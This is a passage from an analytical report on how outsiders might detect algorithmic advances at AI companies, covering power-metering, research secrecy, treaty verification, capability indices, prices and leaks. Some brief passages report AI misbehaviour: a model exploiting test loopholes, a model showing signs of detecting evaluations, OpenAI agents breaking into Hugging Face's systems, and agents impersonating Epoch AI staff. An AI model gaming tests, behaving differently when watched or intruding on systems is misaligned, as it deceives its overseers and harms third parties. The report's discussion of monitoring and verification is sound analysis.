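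In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. An alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 96, far higher than any other sign in this section. But a day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site that did no large-scale training would still set off about three false alarms a day. A verifier would have to combine results from many periods before accusing anyone.

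The evidence also comes entirely from simulation, and no one has yet tried the method on measurements from a real facility with many chips. In the simulation, a single job, training or inference, uses 90% of the AI power. A site with a more even mixture would presumably be harder to interpret. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also cause false alarms. Deliberate disguise makes all these methods less accurate, although Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding from their meter would be expensive.

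The detector also has to ignore small training jobs, because the simulated site runs several in the background whether or not a large run is under way. Much algorithmic research consists of such jobs, so a meter might reliably detect the final run but miss the experiments that made it worthwhile.

For now, outside analysts can't use any of this because they have no meter at the site. Ordinary billing meters record consumption over minutes or hours, which is far too slow to capture the rhythm of power use. Outsiders can usually learn at most whether a site is operating, which Epoch AI sometimes checks with thermal images from drones. Measuring the rhythm requires either the owner's permission or an intelligence operation.

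### Capacity and ambition

A company that finds a more efficient way to train its models will probably keep its chips as busy as before, alternating between calculating and exchanging data in the same pattern, so even an inspector measuring their power use might see no difference.

An AI company's revenue can grow much faster than its spending on compute. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill rose less than fourfold while its revenue rose fourteenfold, according to Tom's Hardware. Better algorithms do not explain all of that gap, since prices, demand and the timing of purchases also matter, but someone who tracked only the compute bill would have badly underestimated the revenue growth.

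Hardware signs can still show which companies could make the most of a new method and which plan to keep competing. But they can't show whether researchers have found one, and long contracts make even a change of plan hard to see. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036, even if its researchers learn to do the same work with far fewer chips.

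## What published research and the movement of researchers reveal

A better training method starts as an idea that a few researchers discuss, write down and test. Later it may show up in a paper or patent application, in a company's hiring, or in what an employee tells an outsider. These signs can appear long before a finished model does, and unlike chips and buildings, some of them are about the method itself.

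### Traces of research before a model exists

The timings in this table follow from the usual order of research work, not from measurements.

| Sign | What it can reveal | When it appears | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | A method and who developed it | After the experiments, sometimes years after | Recruitment and reputation |
| Patents | A method the company wants to own | Usually 18 months after filing | Protection against lawsuits |
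| Public code | Working details of a method | Often alongside a paper or model | Support for customers |
| Conference attendance | Topics a team is following | Months or years before a model | Recruitment, travel budgets |
| Job advertisements | Skills the company lacks | Before the work starts | Growth, or replacing people who left |
| Pay | Which skills are scarce | Before and during the work | A bidding war |
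| Departures | Who holds the knowledge and where it is going | During or after the work | Money, disputes, a new company |
| New teams | A direction managers think worth funding | Early in the work | Reorganisation |

The earliest signs are also the vaguest. A company that advertises for specialists in reinforcement learning wants to do more of it, but so do its competitors, so the advertisement is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. An advertisement for a skill that nobody else is hiring would be better evidence, though a company that cared about secrecy could recruit for it privately. These signs also tend to appear together because a single decision can produce several of them. A company that sets up a new team will advertise jobs, raise its pay offers and hire people away from competitors.

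Published papers can describe new algorithms in detail. "Attention Is All You Need" explained how the Transformer worked in 2017, and anyone could read it. But it was hard to tell that this paper mattered more than the many others that claimed an improvement.

Patents are unlikely to reveal the training methods an observer most needs to know about. A company that patents a training method must disclose it, and would then struggle to prove that a competitor was using it internally, so it may keep the method secret instead. Governments can also block publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows this for patent applications that affect national security. In the 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on nuclear chain reactions secret.

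### Georgy Flyorov and the missing fission papers

When researchers stop publishing on a topic, that can also be a sign of secret work, and the best-known example comes from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the armed forces, he got hold of some recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons.

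Flyorov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised his research, and enclosed pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

Flyorov was right, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942, more than three years before the first American test. But the silence in the journals was weaker evidence than his being right suggests.

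Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how physicists stopped publishing their research on nuclear fission. In early 1939, Szilard tried to get physicists in several countries to withhold their results on chain reactions. The attempt collapsed when a French team led by Frédéric Joliot insisted on publishing, and the French results helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany. After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld papers on fission and on anything else of possible military interest. American physicists mostly kept publishing until June 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks, the committee had imposed total censorship on American fission research, with no help from the government.

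At that point, the US government's uranium committee was doing almost nothing. In *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded for the same museum, the historian says Roosevelt did not tell his advisers to explore a bomb until October 1941. A Soviet physicist who noticed the American silence in late 1940 and inferred a large government weapons programme would have been at least a year too early.

Scientists also stopped publishing on fission in countries that weren't building a bomb. Germany had a research project but essentially decided not to pursue a weapon. In the Soviet Union, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, but the German invasion of June 1941 kept them from publishing the result, and most Soviet fission research stopped. A German reader of Soviet journals could have noticed the same kind of silence that Flyorov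 did and wrongly concluded that the Soviets were building a bomb.

It's also doubtful how much Flyorov's inference influenced Soviet policy. In October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin, a spy got the MAUD report to Moscow. This British government study concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviets did not act on it, partly because the Germans were approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered the start of a project in September 1942, which Holloway links to further intelligence, this time about German work. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also credit secret reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. According to Scientific Russia, Flyorov was not recalled from the front until 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western projects. The missing papers were a good reason to investigate,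 but human sources were needed to confirm that the projects existed.

### Silence at AI companies

Scientists also keep secrets for ordinary competitive reasons. In January 1939, Szilard learned of a telegram from Paris saying that Joliot's experiments were secret, and he concluded that Joliot was working on fission. He was right, or soon would be, but the telegram may have referred to something else. Joliot hadn't started his fission experiments when the person it was addressed to left Paris, and Weart says it isn't clear what the telegram was about.

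The main problem with applying Flyorov's reasoning to AI is that a company with a product to protect has reason to keep its work secret whether or not it has discovered anything remarkable. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish code and to share any patents with the world. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that, from GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights closed and their training procedures secret.

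Industry as a whole has become somewhat less prominent in published AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020 and has since fallen by 14%, which would put it at roughly 9.5%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell noticeably.

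Neither study measures secrecy at the frontier, because both cover industry broadly and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Industry's share of papers can also fall because academics write more of them. But *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that companies may publish material once it no longer gives them an edge. If so, a paper from a leading company shows what the company knew some time ago. Counting conference papers is also becoming less useful because, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, large technology companies now depend less on top conferences to get their work cited.

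Some researchers expect more secrecy. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, and the answers are forecasts rather than observations of what companies do.

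Other developers publish a lot. DeepSeek and Meta described the training of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 in enough detail for Barnett to list the methods they used. Such reports usually come out with the model, too late to warn of it, but they help analysts judge closed companies. Any competent competitor can read them, so the leaders know at least the published methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the open-source community may be several months behind the frontier.

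Silence from a developer that normally publishes is more informative than silence from one that doesn't. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has made a major algorithmic advance. A secretive company might publish nothing about its training methods for a year with probability 0.95 if it has made the advance and 0.85 if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, so a year of silence raises her estimate to only 22%. For a company that usually publishes, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a ratio of 6 and raises her estimate to 60%.

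Even the second company could have an innocent reason, such as a plan to start charging for its best models. The analyst can test this by looking at which subjects have disappeared. A company that has become more commercial will probably publish less about everything. If the company still describes its training data and chips but stops discussing one line of research on which its staff had published regularly, a commercial motive is less likely. That would be closer to what Flyorov noticed, and like him, the analyst would need to know the field well enough to recognize that papers were missing.

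Physicists' wartime silence also ended. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement that called for the release of research withheld during the war, after which historians could compare what physicists had known with what they had published. AI companies have no obligation to release their internal records, so analysts may never learn how often their inferences from missing publications were right.

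### How ideas leave a company

An algorithmic secret can be very small. In 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and help keep a chain reaction going. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret but eventually agreed. German scientists measured the same property incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Learning the correct number might have led them back to carbon.

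Someone who changes jobs can carry a secret of this size in their head. Even if they take no documents and never mention their old employer's methods, they remember which experiments failed and can steer their new colleagues away from repeating them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists this small size as one reason algorithmic secrets are hard to protect.

The chance of keeping a secret depends on how many people know it. If each of n people has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, then

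probability that the secret survives the year = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret known to 10 people has a 90% chance of surviving the year. With 100 people, the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. In practice, some people are more likely to talk than others, and nobody knows the right percentage, but the calculation shows that secrecy depends heavily on whether a company can confine an idea to a small team. It can do so while a few people are testing the idea, but once engineers have to build it into a large training run, more of them need to know at least part of it. Automation makes secrets easier to keep, because AI systems that do the research don't change employer or talk to journalists.

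A departing researcher may share a secret only with a new employer, so outside analysts see just a job change and perhaps, months later, a better model. They may also credit the employer with the invention. Kurchatov saw the stolen British and American documents but couldn't tell most of his colleagues about them, and Holloway says he gained a great reputation for scientific intuition as a result.

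Claims about results often become public without any explanation of the method. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities as pressures against secrecy. A leaked milestone can give analysts some lead time, but boasting makes it less reliable, since a company that is raising money or hiring has reason to sound impressive whether or not it has made progress. A researcher's departure with a specific, checkable claim is stronger evidence than a rumour that something big is coming.

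A leak that informs an observer can also help a competitor catch up. When Kurchatov finally read the MAUD report in late 1942, he learned that Britain had taken the bomb seriously and that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. The physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union essentially copied it. Holloway believes Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without espionage, but more slowly.

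Even with the design, the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans. It had to find uranium and build reactors, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. An AI company that learns of a better algorithm may already own all the chips it needs, so the leader could lose much more of its advantage from a leak. That advantage may already be small. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secret with a 37% chance of lasting a year has about a 60% chance of lasting six months, so the leader could well lose its lead before outsiders learn how it got ahead.

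### Monitoring research under an agreement

Outside analysts must rely on what researchers reveal. Governments could demand more, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how they might check compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. It doesn't specify which research to ban. It starts from a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues that would halt progress towards AI much more intelligent than humans. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their authors argue for such a halt.

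The paper lists 28 mechanisms and judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely the most effective against secret projects. Whistleblowers would need secure channels and perhaps a reward. The US financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone reporting on their own government might also need asylum for their family. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects whistleblowing and interviews to work well, partly because they can test many kinds of claim.

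Intelligence services could search financial records for chip rentals and hiring. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows them to do at chemical plants, with the researcher's own country supervising to prevent abuse. They could also search offices and computers under an international warrant, because researchers usually need to write down their ideas and experiments. Monitoring open sources would mainly identify people who break the rules openly, for instance by publishing banned work on principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear activity.

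Companies known to have the necessary skills would face closer monitoring, including automated checks of their code and advance registration of research plans. Inspectors would also examine training runs on large, registered clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might develop an algorithm on a small hidden cluster, but it would want to use a large one to get the full benefit, and inspectors would detect the new method there.

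Such a ban would make many signs more informative. Unfamiliar algorithms are now routine in training runs, but under a ban they would be evidence of a violation. Hiring a team of algorithm specialists would also be harder to explain. However, observers would learn even less from researchers' silence, because those who obeyed the ban would also stop publishing on the banned subjects.

Monitoring could fail in several ways, according to the paper. The most serious risk is a secret data centre, because a cluster big enough for many algorithmic experiments is too small for any known method to detect reliably. Improvements in training data would be hard even to define in a treaty. Signed declarations from employees would not stop a competent cheat, and lie detectors have not been shown to be reliable for screening.

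Most of the strongest mechanisms depend on people, and human expertise may not stay scarce. The paper estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, with a range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and it will have far fewer employees who might blow the whistle. The paper leaves open whether countries could verify such restrictions at all.

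### Costs to scientific freedom and privacy

Even a very accurate screening programme would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 30 of 30,000 researchers work on a secret project, and the programme identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 90, which is excellent, but it flags about 300 innocent researchers along with 27 guilty ones. Investigators would then have to either examine the private communications or finances of everyone flagged, or accept that most of their suspects had done nothing wrong.

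*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that governments could use verification powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by using them badly. It considers whistleblowing among the least intrusive options. Others, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices or secure offices where phones aren't allowed, would change daily life for everyone in the field.

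Secrecy also harms science. British physicists in the 1930s objected to Szilard's plans because they thought science depends on open criticism and secrecy would corrupt it. Szilard recognised that young physicists who stopped publishing would lose the chance to make a name for themselves, and suggested paying them extra. AI researchers at secretive companies already give up publishing, usually for high salaries, but a legal ban on publishing would also apply to academics who get no such compensation.

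Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that parts of their plan could serve an authoritarian government. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people could end up in control of a superintelligent AI, and they propose narrow powers, international control and transparency as safeguards. Only readers who already think superintelligence is likely and dangerous will be persuaded. Inspectors also could not be fully transparent, because publishing too much about a banned algorithm would spread it.

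## What released models, prices and incidents reveal

Tests of a released model measure what it can do, regardless of whether any improvement came from more chips, cleaner data or a better algorithm. A finished model is therefore the most direct sign of an algorithmic gain, but it gives no advance warning.

Epoch AI rates OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, at 136.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The best earlier model had 130.0. Models without reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year, so o1-mini's release in September 2024 brought more than a year's progress at once. GPT-4.5, which relied on a huge pre-training run instead of reasoning training, came out five months later and scored 137.6, barely higher than o1-mini. Anyone comparing the two could tell that OpenAI had found a better method, but by then o1-mini was already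 on sale.

Released models can also reveal very little about progress for a long time. GPT-4 led the index from March 2023 until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run. Developers presumably made progress that year, but the best publicly measurable score hardly rose.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To compare models over a longer period than any single test can cover, Epoch AI assumes that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve:

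expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores of models that have taken some of the same tests. Suppose a test has D = 150 and a = 0.2 (made-up numbers). A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. Going from 170 to 180 adds less than two percentage points, so the test is no longer useful for models at that level.

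Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and older scores can shift slightly when new results come in. A model needs at least four test results to get a score, and one that excels in a narrow field may score low.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The rate was about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Including GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026, raises that rate to about 16.

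The index is better at showing a trend than at judging one release. Fable 5's 90% confidence interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. A company could therefore release a model with a useful algorithmic advance that still appears to be on trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a statistical method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to its *Our latest work*.

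A clear change in the pace of progress doesn't reveal its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best description was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But developers also began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which allows a model five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

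A single surprising model is even harder to explain. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large training run, general skills that make long tasks easier, and AI tools that speed up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large. If so, much of the jump came from hardware.

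### Tests that run out of room

To measure AI capability, the research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) times human programmers on a set of tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

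The time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of them, so few tasks were hard enough to locate the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR now treats any figure above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks. If an algorithmic breakthrough doubled the horizon of today's best models, the test could show that they had improved but not by how much.

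Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers with a month to spare. Cheating is a separate problem, and according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, one new OpenAI model exploited so many loopholes that METR's testers couldn't measure it.

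Leading models are also approaching the maximum score on mathematics tests. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for that model. Even a model much better at mathematics could score at most two percentage points higher.

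High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI reports that in November 2026 it gave six models real tasks from its office. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### One model, two scores

A model needs surrounding software, often called a harness, to work through a long task. The harness passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions to see whether it can work out the rules and the goal. On its launch day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

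Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains the difference. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The other harness let Astra keep its reasoning between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use this second harness.

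The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one also matters for tracking algorithms, because a software change added 37 percentage points without further training.

Safeguards can lower a model's test scores. When Claude Fable 5's safety filters flagged a request, testers using Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead, in which case the score partly measured the older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this fallback occurred on roughly 8% of the tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

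Models may also detect when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves differently when tested, its public scores could be a poor guide to its ability.

### What prices say about efficiency

Prices seem a natural place to look for better algorithms, since a model that needs less computing should cost less to run. AI companies usually charge by the token, but a customer cares about the price of a finished task:

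price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Better algorithms can reduce the tokens or the operations. Better chips reduce the cost per operation, and competition reduces the markup.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of a given level of test performance falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. Todd estimates that the price of computing usually falls around 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Dividing by that factor leaves a 3.5- to 7-fold yearly fall not explained by cheaper computing.

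Even that is probably too much to credit to algorithms. Some of it may come from thinner markups, and some may come from chips that suit the work better, because speed in FLOP doesn't measure memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that estimate, each unit of raw computing became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents, with no change in the models.

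Token counts help show how much inference compute a model uses, because chips and markups don't affect them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 at the same standard token price, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost $3.76 per task, 20% more, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Anthropic had also cut the price of re-reading stored input by 75%, saving about $1.40 per task. Without that cut, Fable 5.1 would have cost about 65% more than Fable 5. At least part of its higher score came from extra inference compute.

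OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI cut its ordinary token prices by 20% and its price for stored input by 60%. Even if the whole bill had been for stored input, these cuts alone would have lowered the cost only to 40% of GPT-6 Astra's, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens.

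That is fairly good evidence of a better method, although the figures are OpenAI's own. OpenAI's claim to beat Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost is weaker evidence because, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

A larger model might also use fewer tokens, so evidence about size is useful. Among models with public weights, Artificial Analysis finds that size correlates strongly with accuracy on its test of factual knowledge. Fable 5 did unusually well on that test, which suggests it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. If a model improved at reasoning while its factual knowledge stayed flat, a better method would be a likelier explanation than greater size.

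### Revenue and the rent of a chip

Todd calls revenue his favourite test because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks, which exclude Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annual rate of 81-fold.

Total revenue can grow at an accelerating rate even if no company's growth rate rises. Suppose one company earns $100 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $20 million and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 5.9-fold in the second, because the faster company makes up more of the total. Todd thinks something like this explains the recent figures, and he wants to see whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it has no more market share to take. Revenue also depends on prices, on how quickly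 customers adopt new products and on whether a company has enough chips to serve them. Revenue figures can confirm that models have become more useful, but they provide little information about how.

Chip rental prices are a more interesting sign because they might rise when algorithms improve. If better software lets an H100 do more valuable work, companies should be willing to pay more for it. Todd estimates that one H100 could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. When he wrote, in spring 2026, renting the chip cost around $2 an hour. Rents normally fall as newer chips appear, but they had risen 30% in four months.

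Todd treats a rise in chip rental prices only as a possible early sign. A popular new product or a delay in chip deliveries would also raise prices, so the likelihood ratio is probably not much above 1. Still, anyone can look up rental prices, and they could in principle rise while the improved model is still being used only internally, if its developer rented extra chips to run it.

### How far behind open models are

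Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is a rough public measure of catch-up progress. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's scores, shows how long some leading open models took to follow the first closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Released | Index score | First closed model at that level | Lag |
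|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |

The latest estimate of the lag is about four months, but Kimi K3's confidence interval is consistent with about three to seven months. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to tests more aggressively, so the real gap could be wider.

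A shorter lag between the leaders' models and their followers' can mean that the followers have become more efficient, but they may instead have bought more chips or trained on a leader's outputs. The lag between released models also shrinks when a leader delays or withholds its best model, so an open model can appear to be catching up while falling further behind.

Open models are useful to analysts because their size is public. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It scores 145.0 on the index. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scores 129.0 and uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so it performs about 135 times as many operations per token. The newer model may generate far more tokens before it answers, and Alibaba may have trained it on a stronger model's outputs. But chips alone can't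 explain why a model that uses so much less computation per token scores 16 points higher.

### Glimpses of unreleased models

Outsiders occasionally see the work of a model they can't use. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, The Next Web reported. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A checked proof is excellent evidence of capability because anyone can verify it without access to the model. But the proof doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI may have had a new algorithm or used an enormous amount of inference compute on each problem. A list of successes also omits the problems the model couldn't solve.

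OpenAI chose when to publish the mathematics, but it didn't control when an intrusion in July became public. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI didn't know it was responsible until 20 July, when it traced the attack to its own agents. An analyst reading the first disclosure would also have had to consider criminals and foreign intelligence services. The incident became evidence about OpenAI's work only when the company checked its own records. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI decided to slow frontier development in August as a result of the incident.

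Attacks by AI agents don't necessarily come from a frontier company's laboratory. In three incidents in October 2026, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI traced the incidents to an evaluation involving an outside firm, Trajectory Labs.

Many small effects together may be more informative than one dramatic incident. Epoch AI saw a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Claude Mythos appeared and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. A similar spike with no known model to explain it would be a reason to look for an undisclosed one. People who maintain important software might notice an increase even sooner. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited two unknown flaws in V8, Google's browser engine, during testing.

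Companies also show unfinished models on purpose. OpenAI introduced o3-preview in December 2024, about four months before it released o3. The preview scored nearly 80% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the ARC series, but the public version did worse, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The preview gave observers early notice of o3 but an exaggerated idea of its abilities. Some models are never released. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so a history based only on released models would omit it.

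These cases allow a very rough estimate of how often to expect a glimpse. The mathematics, the intrusion, o3-preview and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra make four in the two years to December 2026, or two a year. If glimpses come at random at a rate r, then

probability of at least one in t years = 1 − e^(−rt)

For a model that stays internal for four months, this gives a probability of 49%. Counting only the intrusion and the GPT-6.1 Astra news, which didn't depend on OpenAI deciding to show off its work, lowers it to 28%.

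The list is certainly incomplete, and glimpses cluster around particular projects, so neither figure is very reliable. All four cases also involve OpenAI, which often announces its work. A quieter company would presumably give outsiders fewer chances to notice its models, and a model used to improve chip design or training methods might never interact with anyone else's systems.

### What forecasters watch

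Several forecasters have published lists of signs that AI progress is speeding up. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a forum post written around the start of 2025, lists reasoning models that keep improving outside mathematics and code, wide use of agents for long tasks, rising spending on data centres, an impressive larger model, and about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning. Todd's list from spring 2026 is shorter, and its items are easier to measure: Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability, the next few scores on Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's revenue, the price of compute, and better estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

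Neither list was meant to separate algorithms from hardware. The table sorts the main indicators by how they should change if a company finds a better algorithm but keeps the same chips.

| Indicator | Response to a better algorithm | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of new models | Rise on release | Bigger training runs, tuning to tests |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Rises on release, until the tasks run out | More inference compute, better harnesses |
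| Success on messy tasks with no clear answer | Rises, but is hard to measure | Better access to a customer's files and tools |
| Revenue | Rises months later, if customers notice | Market share, prices, spare capacity |
| Rent of a chip | May rise before release | Chip shortages, popular products |
| Spending on data centres | May not change | Customer demand, access to finance |
| A larger model | No response needed | More chips |
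| A breakthrough like reasoning | Is itself the better algorithm | Hype |

Capability index scores reflect algorithmic progress much better than spending on data centres does, and forecasters have begun to bet on them. AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2026 uses Epoch AI's index as its measure of general capability. Traders in a Manifold market, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, at one point put the chance of a score of at least 170 at 73%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 155, so the trend of 14 points a year would have led to about 169. Traders were therefore betting on slightly faster progress from any cause.

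A breakthrough is the most relevant item on either list, but it is also the hardest to use, because outsiders usually recognise one from the models it produces, as they did with o1. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* says that the most important question is probably how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that anyone outside the leading companies is unlikely to be able to see the answer.

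## What can be seen only from inside a company

An AI company records the training compute behind each of its models, the test scores of models it hasn't released, and the compute its latest methods save. Outside analysts can only estimate these figures. In 2026, Anthropic opened many of these records to METR, the research group that measures time horizons. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it gives its answer in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

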